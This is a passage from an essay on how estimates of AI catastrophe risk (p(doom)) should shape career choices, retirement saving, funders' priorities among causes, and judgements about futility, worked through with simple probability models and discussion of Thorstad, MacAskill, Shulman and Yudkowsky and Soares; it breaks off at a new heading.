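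A better version of the mugging objection is that the probability isn't based on good evidence. One commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth acting on if good astronomical data support it, but that made-up probabilities are suspect because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Airlines have records of engine failures, but nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes, and the guesses in the table differ widely. In reply, the post recommends lowering the estimate to account for weak evidence, by a factor of a hundred if necessary, and then taking the lower figure at face value. That seems right, but lowering 10 in a million by a factor of a hundred gives 0.1 in a million, which is below the post's own threshold.

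### The chance of doing harm

People who work on AI safety can make things worse, unlike the mugger in Thornley's story, who either helps or does nothing. Many of them believe that some colleagues they respect are doing so. In the comments on the student's post, one sceptic wrote that much past safety research had probably been harmful, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another thought that even useless work does harm by taking attention away from better work, and that the hard part of a safety career is making sure it does more good than harm.

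Suppose a career has a probability $h$ of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. Its expected effect is multiplied by $1-2h$. Four-fifths of the benefit remains at the 10% chance of harm that the student suggested in reply, but only a fifth remains at 40%. Above 50%, the person should stay out of the field, and a higher p(doom) makes joining it a worse mistake.

The first sceptic advised that nobody should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how earlier work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. This is a demanding standard for a graduate, but it addresses a larger uncertainty than refining p(doom) would. The choice of job also matters, because someone who develops a training method that makes models both safer and more useful runs a much greater risk of doing harm than someone who drafts inspection rules.

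### How the effect depends on the level of risk

Suppose safety work succeeds if its quality exceeds some unknown threshold. More work then matters most when the field is likely to end up near that threshold. If the field will probably fall far short of it or easily exceed it, a little more quality will rarely change the outcome.

The logistic model makes this precise. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and the model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount to the logarithm of those odds. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe and $L$ the log-odds of survival:

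$$L = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{L}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dp}{dL} = -p(1-p).$$

A small effort that adds $\varepsilon$ to the log-odds therefore lowers the risk by about $\varepsilon\,p(1-p)$. The last column below assumes a career that adds 0.0001.

| Risk of catastrophe | $p(1-p)$ | Risk removed by the career |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 in a million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 in a million |
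| 90% | 0.09 | 9 in a million |
| 99% | About 0.01 | 1 in a million |

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% have equally good reason to take a job reducing that risk, and both have less reason than someone who puts it at 50%. The reasons at 10% and 90% are equal only when the effort has a small effect. A project large enough to double the odds of survival would lower a 90% risk by about 8 percentage points, to 82%, and a 10% risk by about 5 points.

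The student's model, in which research removes a fixed share of the risk, differs greatly from the logistic model when the risk is high. In the student's model, a career is worth almost four times as much at a risk of 99% as at 25%, but in the logistic model it is worth about a nineteenth as much. The logistic model is more believable here, because a risk of 99% probably means that several problems would each be enough to cause a catastrophe, and solving one would leave the others. When the risk is low, the two models nearly agree, because $1-p$ is close to 1.

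### When one figure covers different worlds

The logistic model can mislead when someone applies it to an overall risk. A person who says 90% may think that the risk is 90% however the facts turn out, or that four scenarios in five are already lost and the fifth could go either way, which also averages to 90%. In the second case, $p(1-p)$ is zero in the lost scenarios and 0.25 in the fifth, so the average is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ instead of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

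In general, if the risk varies from scenario to scenario with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\text{average of } p(1-p) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p).$$

A given amount of effort achieves less the more the risk varies between scenarios. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, but thinks AI is almost certainly either easy or hopeless to control, can have less influence than someone who puts it at 90% but thinks the outcome is still open.

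The formula also sets an upper limit on the average, which is a good reason to care about the overall level of risk. If the overall risk is 1% or 99%, the average can't be above about 0.01, whatever the scenarios look like. An extreme p(doom) therefore shows that a unit of effort achieves little, unless the effort shifts the odds much more in some scenarios than in others. A middling p(doom) doesn't show whether a unit of effort achieves much or little.

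X and Y both put the overall risk at 9%, but they should choose different careers. X thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to be built and, if built, 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. For Y, these probabilities are 10% and 90%. Safety research matters only if someone builds superintelligence, so its average leverage is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for X and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ for Y. A unit of effort on a campaign to lower the odds of superintelligence has a leverage of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ on the probability that it is built, for both X and Y. Preventing superintelligence removes a 10% risk for X and a 90% risk for Y, so the campaign's leverage on the overall risk is 0.009 for X and 0.081 for Y. If they are equally good at both jobs and care only about the risk, X should do safety research and Y should campaign.

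### Planning for worlds where one can help

If four out of five equally likely scenarios are lost, a career that helps only in the fifth, with a leverage of 0.25 there, has a leverage of 0.05 overall. Someone who plans as if the fifth scenario were certain will therefore overvalue that career by a factor of five. The error cancels out when every option pays off only in that scenario, but it distorts the comparison with a career that would be valuable in any case.

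Weighting by impact avoids the mistake. It means multiplying what a plan achieves in each scenario by the scenario's probability, then adding the results. Suppose someone wants to work on AI regulation but doesn't know how much political support it will have. Any law that passes with very little support will be too weak, and if there is a lot of support, governments will act without help. The work is most useful in between, but low support is the most likely case. The illustrative figures below give the risk removed, in millionths.

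| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Plan made for a moderate appetite | Broader plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0 | 3 |
| Moderate | 30% | 10 | 8 |
| High | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The broader plan is better because it does some good in the most likely world. A person who planned only for the world where they can help most would choose the first plan instead.

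Another danger of planning for convenient worlds is that each additional unlikely assumption makes the planned-for world less probable. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) describes this in a dialogue about computer security. Amber hears that her company's drones will almost certainly be insecure, and suggests assuming that this is false, since otherwise she can't win. Coral, the security expert, can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but thinks that doing it more often is madness. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with an independent 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.2%.

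A small exercise suggests that people do this without noticing. In *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope*, a workshop organiser asked three junior AI alignment researchers to plan a complete solution to a level of a puzzle game before making a move. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. Each did this three times, and all nine assumptions were false. If the 70% had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of that would have been about 2 in 100,000.

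A result from three people playing a game full of deliberate traps doesn't show how researchers plan real projects, and a later group with more experienced people did better. But the mistake would be hard to detect in AI safety, where a plan may take years to fail. A person choosing a career can at least write down what has to be true for the work to matter, and estimate each probability before multiplying them together.

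### Long training and late payoffs

A person who trains for years before starting work needs to know how soon the important decisions about AI will be made. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios, in which AI that can do AI research by itself arrives within a couple of years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau that might last several decades. Some people plan for the earliest date because the world would be least prepared then and each worker would matter most. Todd replies that a student can do little by that date, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful as a new graduate. He advises most younger people to plan for somewhat later dates and established people to concentrate on the early ones.

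Suppose there is a 30% chance that the decisive period comes within two years, a 40% chance that it comes between two and ten years from now, and a 30% chance that it comes later. Suppose also that starting work today is worth 1 unit in each case, and that training is worth nothing until it ends. To match starting today, a two-year degree then has to make the person about 1.4 times as effective ($1/0.7$). If work in the earliest case is worth three times as much, the degree has to make them about 2.3 times as effective. Ten years of working up through government would have to make them about 3.3 times as effective, or 5.3 times if work in the earliest case is worth triple.

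Todd's 10-fold gain easily passes both tests, but it describes people who succeeded. If only one in five reaches an influential position and the rest become no more effective, the average gain is 2.8-fold, which is too small to justify the gamble. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about when AI will transform the world, adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early.

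None of these calculations uses p(doom), but it does matter when choosing between two kinds of career. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes lowering the risk of an AI takeover from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by making it harder for a few people to seize power using AI. Improving that future is worthwhile only if there is no takeover, so its value is proportional to the chance of avoiding one. A career spent on it is therefore worth nine times as much at a 10% risk of takeover as at a 90% risk. Under the logistic model, a career spent lowering the risk is worth the same at both levels. The overall level of risk can therefore determine which career is better, and a person who becomes much more pessimistic has a reason to switch from improving the future to lowering the risk.

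The unconditional probability also matters for careers that have nothing to do with AI. A forester whose trees mature in 40 years should discount the benefit by the chance of a catastrophe before then. A 9% risk reduces the benefit by only 9%, which would rarely change anyone's plans. The chance that AI makes the work unnecessary can matter much more. X and Y have the same p(doom), but X thinks there is an 81% chance that superintelligence arrives and goes well, and Y thinks the chance is 1%. If it does go well, superintelligence might do in a week what a medical researcher had trained for ten years to do. X should therefore hesitate before training for a slow career, while Y has little reason to worry about this.

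Todd goes further and doubts that asking which jobs will still exist in 40 years is important, even for selfish reasons. He argues that by then either a catastrophe will have happened or people will probably be so rich that their material needs are met. His interviewer pointed out that this assumes someone deals with inequality. The argument also leaves out Todd's own third scenario, in which AI stalls for decades and an ordinary career lasts as long as it used to. 80,000 Hours describes its focus on AI as a bet that might not pay off.

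### Saving for retirement

The same question applies to retirement saving, and some people have already changed how they save. Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI will create abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The Wharton professor Olivia Mitchell calls this advice risky (Pension Research Council, 2026, *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy*).

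*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests, as a compromise, that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. If transformative AI means superintelligence, X would save 10% of the normal amount and Y 90%. Both would save 91% if they used p(doom) instead, because p(doom) leaves out the futures in which AI makes everyone rich.

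The rule is reasonable for someone with a moderate fear of poverty, but it sets savings too low for many people. *Rational retirement plans* includes the objection that reaching old age with no savings is very bad, even if it is unlikely. In a simple model with no other pension, let $q$ be the chance that the savings will be needed and let $\gamma$ measure how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. The best ratio of saving to spending is proportional to $q^{1/\gamma}$. If X would normally save 15% of income and $q$ is 10%, the rule gives 1.5%. The model gives 1.7% when $\gamma$ is 1, but 7.6% when $\gamma$ is 3. So a cautious person who is 90% sure that savings won't matter should still save about half the usual amount.

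A reply to *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a post about people who skip pensions because of AI, points out that some American retirement accounts allow early withdrawals, so savings in them could support someone who leaves a job to work unpaid on AI safety.

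## Setting priorities among causes

A charitable foundation can divide its money among AI risk, other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and present needs such as global health. To do this well, it has to estimate how much good more money would do in each area. The probability of AI catastrophe is one input to its estimate for AI risk, and people disagree about how precisely a funder needs to know it.

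### Whether 1% is enough

In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, the forum writer harsimony argues that a rough probability of AI catastrophe is enough for setting priorities. Harsimony estimates that AI plausibly has more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) this century, and that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem to have less than that. If so, AI is the largest existential risk wherever its probability lies between 1% and 99%.

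The premise about the other dangers is doubtful. In 2020 Toby Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at 10%, and the risk from engineered pandemics and other or unforeseen human-made dangers at about 8.6% in total. If those dangers are that large, an AI risk of 1% might not come first. One commenter asked whether the 1% covered the next 10 years or the next 80, and pointed out that the largest risk need not be the best one to spend money on. Harsimony agreed that a funder has to multiply the size of a risk by how much the funder can change it.

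Suppose the premise is right, and humanity faces an AI risk of $a$ and one other danger with a risk of $b = 1\%$. Humanity survives only if it avoids both, which has a probability of $(1-a)(1-b)$. Removing one percentage point of AI risk therefore raises the chance of survival by $1-b$ percentage points, and removing one point of the other risk raises it by $1-a$ points. The table shows the value of AI work divided by the value of work on the other danger, under three assumptions about what the same amount of money achieves in each area.

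| AI risk | Removes the same number of points | Removes the same fraction of the risk | Adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 99 | 50 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 891 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 99 |

AI never ranks below the other causes, so harsimony is right about the ranking. But a foundation also has to decide how much to spend on each cause. If each doubling of a cause's budget removes the same small fraction of its risk, the best split gives AI half the money at an AI risk of 1%, 92% at 10% and 99% at 50%. The split therefore depends heavily on whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but hardly at all on whether it is 50% or 90%.

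Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% and lowering it from 99% to 90% both add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, which is the number to compare with their costs. In the comments, harsimony also said that both changes make the future ten times as valuable, but only the second does. The first raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, so the expected value of the future grows by a factor of only 1.1.

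### What a credible estimate would be worth

Carl Shulman, who works on prioritisation, replied that his experience was the opposite. He said he would take "robust broadly credible values" for the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. He argued that such values are critical for setting budgets across causes, and even more so for working out whether an intervention does good or harm. He gave the example of a government deciding whether to race to build AI, which has to weigh the chance of an accident against the harm if somebody else gets the technology first.

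The discussion also quotes Holden Karnofsky on how the difficulty of alignment should guide funders. If good arguments showed that alignment was very hard, he would want funders to pay for persuasion and for coordination between developers. If good arguments showed that it wasn't, funders could pay to speed up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely.

The probability of AI catastrophe can determine whether a grant does good or harm. Suppose a grant speeds up a responsible company, which lowers by one percentage point the chance that a dictator gets superintelligence first. Suppose also that a future under the dictator would be worth half as much as one without. The extra speed leaves less time for safety work, which raises the risk of AI catastrophe by a fiftieth of its current level. If that risk is $p$, the grant gains about $0.005(1-p)$ of the value of a good future and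 loses about $0.02p$, so it does more good than harm only if $p$ is below 20%.

Here $p$ is the risk if someone builds superintelligence, since the grant makes no difference otherwise. X, who puts that risk at 10%, should make the grant, and Y, who puts it at 90%, should oppose it. If they used their shared p(doom) of 9% instead, both would make the grant.

A better estimate can be worth a lot in such a case. A funder who thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 5% or 50% should turn the grant down, because the harm at 50% would outweigh the gain at 5%. If the funder could learn which figure was right, it would make the grant only at 5%. Its expected gain would then rise from zero to about 0.19% of the value of a good future, which is half of what the grant achieves at 5%.

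Harsimony answered that a risk above 1% was enough to settle whether interventions help or harm, and that in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would make companies and governments very cautious. The grant is a counterexample to the first claim. The second is more persuasive, but it concerns a perfect world, and Shulman asked for values that were *broadly credible*. If governments believed an estimate of 20%, they might change their behaviour far more than one funder could by refining a private estimate from 15% to 20%.

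Shulman didn't give any cut-offs. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a later forum post, complains about this and gives a made-up example: race if p(doom) is below 2%, don't race if it is above 10%, and treat racing as a last resort in between. Such cut-offs would be useful, but they can't be universal. The 20% above, for example, depends on how bad the dictator would be and how much safety work the extra speed displaces.

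### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

The usual argument for putting AI risk ahead of present needs is that a catastrophe would also destroy a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk usually weakens this argument, although many people assume the opposite.

He starts from a model of Ord's. Each century of human existence has the same value $v$, and in each century humanity has the same probability $r$ of going extinct. The expected value of the world is then

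$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand. If humanity is certain to survive the present century, the figure becomes $v/r$, because this century counts in full and the later ones are more likely to happen. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ removes $fr$ of risk, so it is worth

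$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The $r$ cancels, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. Harris's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, explains the result intuitively. A high risk means the future will probably be short, so there is less to save, while halving a low risk doesn't remove much risk.

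Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $0.01v/r$, which is $0.05v$ when $r$ is 20% and $v$ when $r$ is 1%. On this model, someone who thinks the risk is 20 times as high should value each percentage point of reduction one-twentieth as much.

Thorstad then assumes that value grows over time, so that the $n$th century from now is worth $n$ or $n^2$ times as much as this one. This makes safety work more valuable, but high risk also reduces the value of that work more. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

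| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.1v$ | $0.5v$ | $4.5v$ |
| 2% | $0.1v$ | $5v$ | $495v$ |
| 0.2% | $0.1v$ | $50v$ | $49{,}950v$ |

Lasting reductions also help less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and carries a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in all future centuries would be worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

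Five centuries of human life is still a great deal, so a funder shouldn't read this as an argument that present needs come first. Suppose a health charity can add a year of healthy life for 100 dollars, and count a century of human existence as 800 billion life-years. A billion dollars spent on health then adds 10 million life-years. To match that, a billion dollars spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by the following amounts:

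| Future risk | Value of surviving this century | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every century | 5 centuries | 2.5 in a million |
| 1% every century | 100 centuries | 0.1 in a million |
| 0.01% in every century after this one | 10,000 centuries | 0.001 in a million |

The pessimist's bar is about 2,000 times as high as the one in the last row, but it is still low. Even the lowest estimate of one career's effect, 0.01 in a million, would meet it if a billion dollars paid for 250 such careers. Thorstad accepts that safety work may be very valuable but denies that it is astronomically more valuable than everything else. His argument makes the most difference for speculative projects with a very small chance of working, because they can meet the lower bar but not the pessimist's.

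### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad thinks the best way to combine a high risk today with an enormously valuable future is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Let the dangerous period last $N$ centuries at a risk of $r$, with a risk of $r_l$ per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth

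$$fv\bigl[1-(1-r)^N\bigr] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which never exceeds $v$. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be huge. The table gives Thorstad's results for a cut of a tenth when $r$ is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
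| 1% | $1.6v$ | $0.9v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $16v$ | $8.3v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01% | $160v$ | $82v$ | $26.9v$ | $3v$ | $0.1v$ |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should try hard to survive it. The other faces that risk for a year, will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

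If the danger lasts only for this century, the formula reduces to $frv/r_l$. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth the same at any level of risk, and removing a given fraction of the risk is worth more when the risk is high. In this case, the common intuition that a bigger danger deserves more money is correct.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds them too weak. One is that humanity might become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But even for a country with only 5% of the world's people, joining a united world would multiply its reason to care about everyone's survival by at most about 20. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad says pessimists need a much bigger change than that.

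Another argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of a society that spends more on safety as it grows richer and has more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. He mainly objects that consumption creates the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly worry about new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

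Finally, people might settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over a century, compared with one in six from all causes combined. An AI that could take over Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars.

Shulman is more optimistic and expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. *Duration of the time of perils*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo, quotes his reasons, which include cheap ways to detect and block pandemics, and small supply chains that can regrow after a disaster. He also thinks aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

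Shulman also argues that nobody needs to be sure of this. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20% forever, removing a percentage point of risk is worth about $1.05v$ instead of $0.05v$. Thorstad answers that even a 1% chance needs supporting arguments. Under the hypothesis, a quantity that has recently risen will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. Without a specific reason to expect this, he might give it less than one chance in a million.

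Critics of the constant-risk model can also reply that someone who doesn't know the true risk should expect it to look lower over time, because surviving is evidence of safety. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The expected risk per century is about 10% now, but for anyone alive after ten more centuries it would be about 2%.

Being unsure whether the risk per century is always 20% or always 0.01% doesn't make safety work more valuable, although it can look like a time of perils, when risk is high now and low later. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.1v$ in either case, where $v$ is the value of one century. A funder who thought the two cases equally likely might multiply the average reduction in risk, one percentage point, by the average value of surviving this century, about $5{,}000v$, and get $50v$. That is 500 times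 too much, because it combines the large risk of one world with the long future of the other. Safety work has enormous value only if the *same* world is dangerous now and safe later.

Superintelligence could produce that kind of world, but Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for the paper. It is probably the most important case for a funder comparing AI risk with other causes. Anyone who thinks AI could defeat all of humanity has some reason to think an aligned AI could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. The danger from AI may also be largely a one-time danger, since a well-aligned superintelligence would have a head start on any later rival. But it would have to keep good goals for an extremely long time, and perhaps get along with AI systems whose goals had changed in distant settlements. These difficulties are strong reasons to doubt that safety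 would last forever, but they don't justify putting the chance near one in a million.

### Surviving everything else

Thorstad's argument adds a probability that p(doom) leaves out, the chance that humanity survives all other risks after avoiding an AI catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, preventing an AI catastrophe saves a long future only one time in a hundred. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad lists ignoring this background risk as one of the mistakes that inflate estimates of the value of safety work.

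Forethought's *Supplement* to a series of essays on improving the future, by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), includes a similar factor. The *Supplement* multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving later centuries and by the value of the future if both happen. MacAskill and Trammell then drop the chance of surviving later centuries, because they assume nobody can change it and it is the same for every action they compare. That is reasonable when comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention, since the benefits of both are mainly long-term, but not when comparing either with global health, because the benefits of curing someone today don't depend on $s$.

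The value of $s$ may also depend on how humanity avoids the catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a long future if an aligned superintelligence protects it, and a 10% chance under a permanent ban on building superintelligence. Building superintelligence with a risk $p$ of catastrophe gives a $0.5(1-p)$ chance of a long future, so the ban is better only if $p$ is above 80%. X would oppose the ban and Y would support it. If the ban were temporary, and people used the time to find a safe way to build superintelligence, the chance of a long future under the ban might rise to 40%. The ban would then be better at any risk above 20%.

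The value of a ban on superintelligence depends on how well humanity would manage other risks without it, a forecast that almost nobody states. Two funders who agree about the risk from superintelligence can still disagree about a ban if only one of them expects humanity to manage pandemics and nuclear weapons without superintelligence.

### Work that pays off only if humans stay in control

Some causes are valuable roughly in proportion to the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, as are careers spent improving the future. These causes include deciding what rights digital minds should have and agreeing on who may use resources in space.

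In an online exchange about how to prepare for rapid AI progress, one participant compared someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If a given effort solves the same fraction of either problem, the first person should value work against a takeover 60 times as much as the second does, and should value preparation that matters only if there is no takeover $40/99$, or about 0.4 times, as much. A funder who moved from 1% to 60% would have a strong reason to spend more on takeover risk, but only a modest reason to care less about the other preparation.

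The figure of 60 depends on the assumption about fractions. It falls to 24 if an effort instead adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival, and to 1 if it removes the same number of percentage points. The 0.4 is the same in all three cases because it reflects only how often the other preparation could matter.

The other participant put the risk at about 90%, which lowers the 0.4 to 0.1, and argued that even 0.1 was too high. If the only way to avoid a takeover is not to build superintelligence, most of the problems superintelligence would create never arise. X, who gives superintelligence an 81% chance of arriving and going well, should value preparing for that outcome 81 times as much as Y, who gives it a 1% chance.

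### Surviving and flourishing

A funder who cares about the long run might still prefer improving the future to making sure humanity survives. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates "surviving", which means avoiding futures of almost no value, from "flourishing", which means how good the future is if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve less than 10% of the value it could.

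If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best possible one, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the 20% risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the average quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

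If $S$ is the chance of surviving and $F$ is the value of the future given survival, the ratio of the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}.$$

MacAskill calculates it for the first three rows below. The last two are other views that someone might hold.

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Flourishing gain divided by survival gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
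| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

The overall probability is the right one here because $S$ depends on the total chance of catastrophe, whatever its cause and however people respond. A funder who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of losing everything would see no difference in scale between the two problems.

The low value of $F$ is more controversial. MacAskill thinks that even a future that is wonderful by today's standards could be far from the best possible. Someone who would be content with a peaceful, free and prosperous world of a hundred billion people might put $F$ at 90%, which would make survival the bigger problem.

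The good that money can do also depends on more than the size of the problem. MacAskill considers this the weakest point in his case, because it is less clear what anyone can do to improve the distant future. He and Trammell guess that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on, so neglect and difficulty roughly cancel out. The ranges are wide, and MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work deserve similar priority.

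One reason for the neglect is that people already want to survive. The supplement estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. If governments eventually spend even a small part of that, a foundation's money will make less difference to survival.

MacAskill and Trammell also warn that a world that needs saving may have a less valuable future than average. Suppose half of possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible. The other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run worlds, so a future saved from catastrophe is worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across all worlds.

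That calculation assumes that safety work prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in both kinds of world. If it instead removed one percentage point of risk in each, the futures it saved would be worth the full 10% on average. Safety work might even be most effective in well-run worlds, where people are more likely to use its results.

Improving the future and protecting it can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. On average, the future would be worth 99% of its potential without this government and 95% with it. A funder who looked only at existential risk would support the government even though it would lower the future's expected value.

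The level of risk matters here too. The same government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5%. An international deal that lowered the risk of AI catastrophe from 60% to 15%, as in the earlier example, would be worth signing even if it made the future up to 53% less valuable.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case as *Beyond Existential Risk*, objects that most permanent arrangements with predictable long-run effects would leave humanity with less than a tenth of what it could have had. Those arrangements would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so a funder trying to prevent existential catastrophes would already be working against them. But that funder's estimate of existential risk would have to include them, and could be much higher than an estimate covering only extinction and AI takeover.

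## Deciding whether the effort is futile

Anyone who compares causes by how much good their money would do assumes that somebody can reduce the risk from AI. Some people read that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and conclude that trying to prevent it is futile. This means that no available action changes the chance of catastrophe enough to be worth taking.

A reader gets from the warning to that conclusion in three steps. First, the reader drops the "if", which turns a danger of building superintelligence into a forecast that everyone will die. Second, the reader assumes that nothing anyone does can change the forecast. Third, if a small chance of survival remains, the reader dismisses it as not worth the effort. Any of these steps could be right, but each needs evidence that the warning doesn't contain.

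### Dropping the "if"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and they use it to argue for action. Their online supplement *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The shout is useful only because the friend can still put the poison down. Another supplement, *Resources for Chapter 13*, concludes that humanity should ban advanced AI development worldwide for a long time. The book's website also answers "No" to the question "Is the situation hopeless?"

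In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast interview, Soares says he has lost hope in alignment research because a failure with the first superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. But he denies that he is predicting everyone's death, and he is hopeful about international agreement. He points to the hole in the ozone layer, which began to heal after countries agreed to ban the chemicals that caused it.

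A reader can treat the risk of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence as the overall risk only if they are nearly certain that someone will build it. Suppose the risk is 95% if someone builds it, and nothing else could cause an AI catastrophe. The overall risk is then above 90% only if the chance that someone builds it is above about 95%. Arguments about how AI systems work can't establish that chance, because it depends mostly on what governments and companies will do.

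Soares gave something close to an unconditional estimate when he told The Spectator that his best guess is that someone born today is more likely to die by AI than to graduate from high school. If nine in ten children would otherwise graduate, his guess implies a chance of dying by AI before graduation above about 47%. That is a terrible forecast, but it is compatible with a good chance that the world stops in time.

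Other people supply the missing political premise. One online critic of the book argued that a treaty can't achieve what Yudkowsky and Soares want, and that with a more realistic political analysis they might have called the book "Everyone's Going to Die". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, is also less optimistic than the book's last chapter about stopping superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed.

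Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that no country would want to rush ahead if it understood the threat. They note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody would win. This answers the critics only if leaders come to share the book's view of the technology. A government that put the risk at 10% might understand the book and still prefer to race. So the chance of a ban depends heavily on how many leaders the book's argument can convince.

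Still, doubts about a ban are a different kind of pessimism from doubts about alignment, and they require different work. A given improvement in the politics is worth more when the technology is more dangerous.

Yudkowsky sets a very high bar for that improvement. The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* quotes him as saying that the book will have succeeded if it helps bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything less is "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". If he means that no smaller measure can help, a reader who thinks a treaty is impossible has some reason to despair. But a smaller measure could still make a treaty more likely, and Yudkowsky earlier advised people to value even tiny improvements.

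### Treating the forecast as fixed

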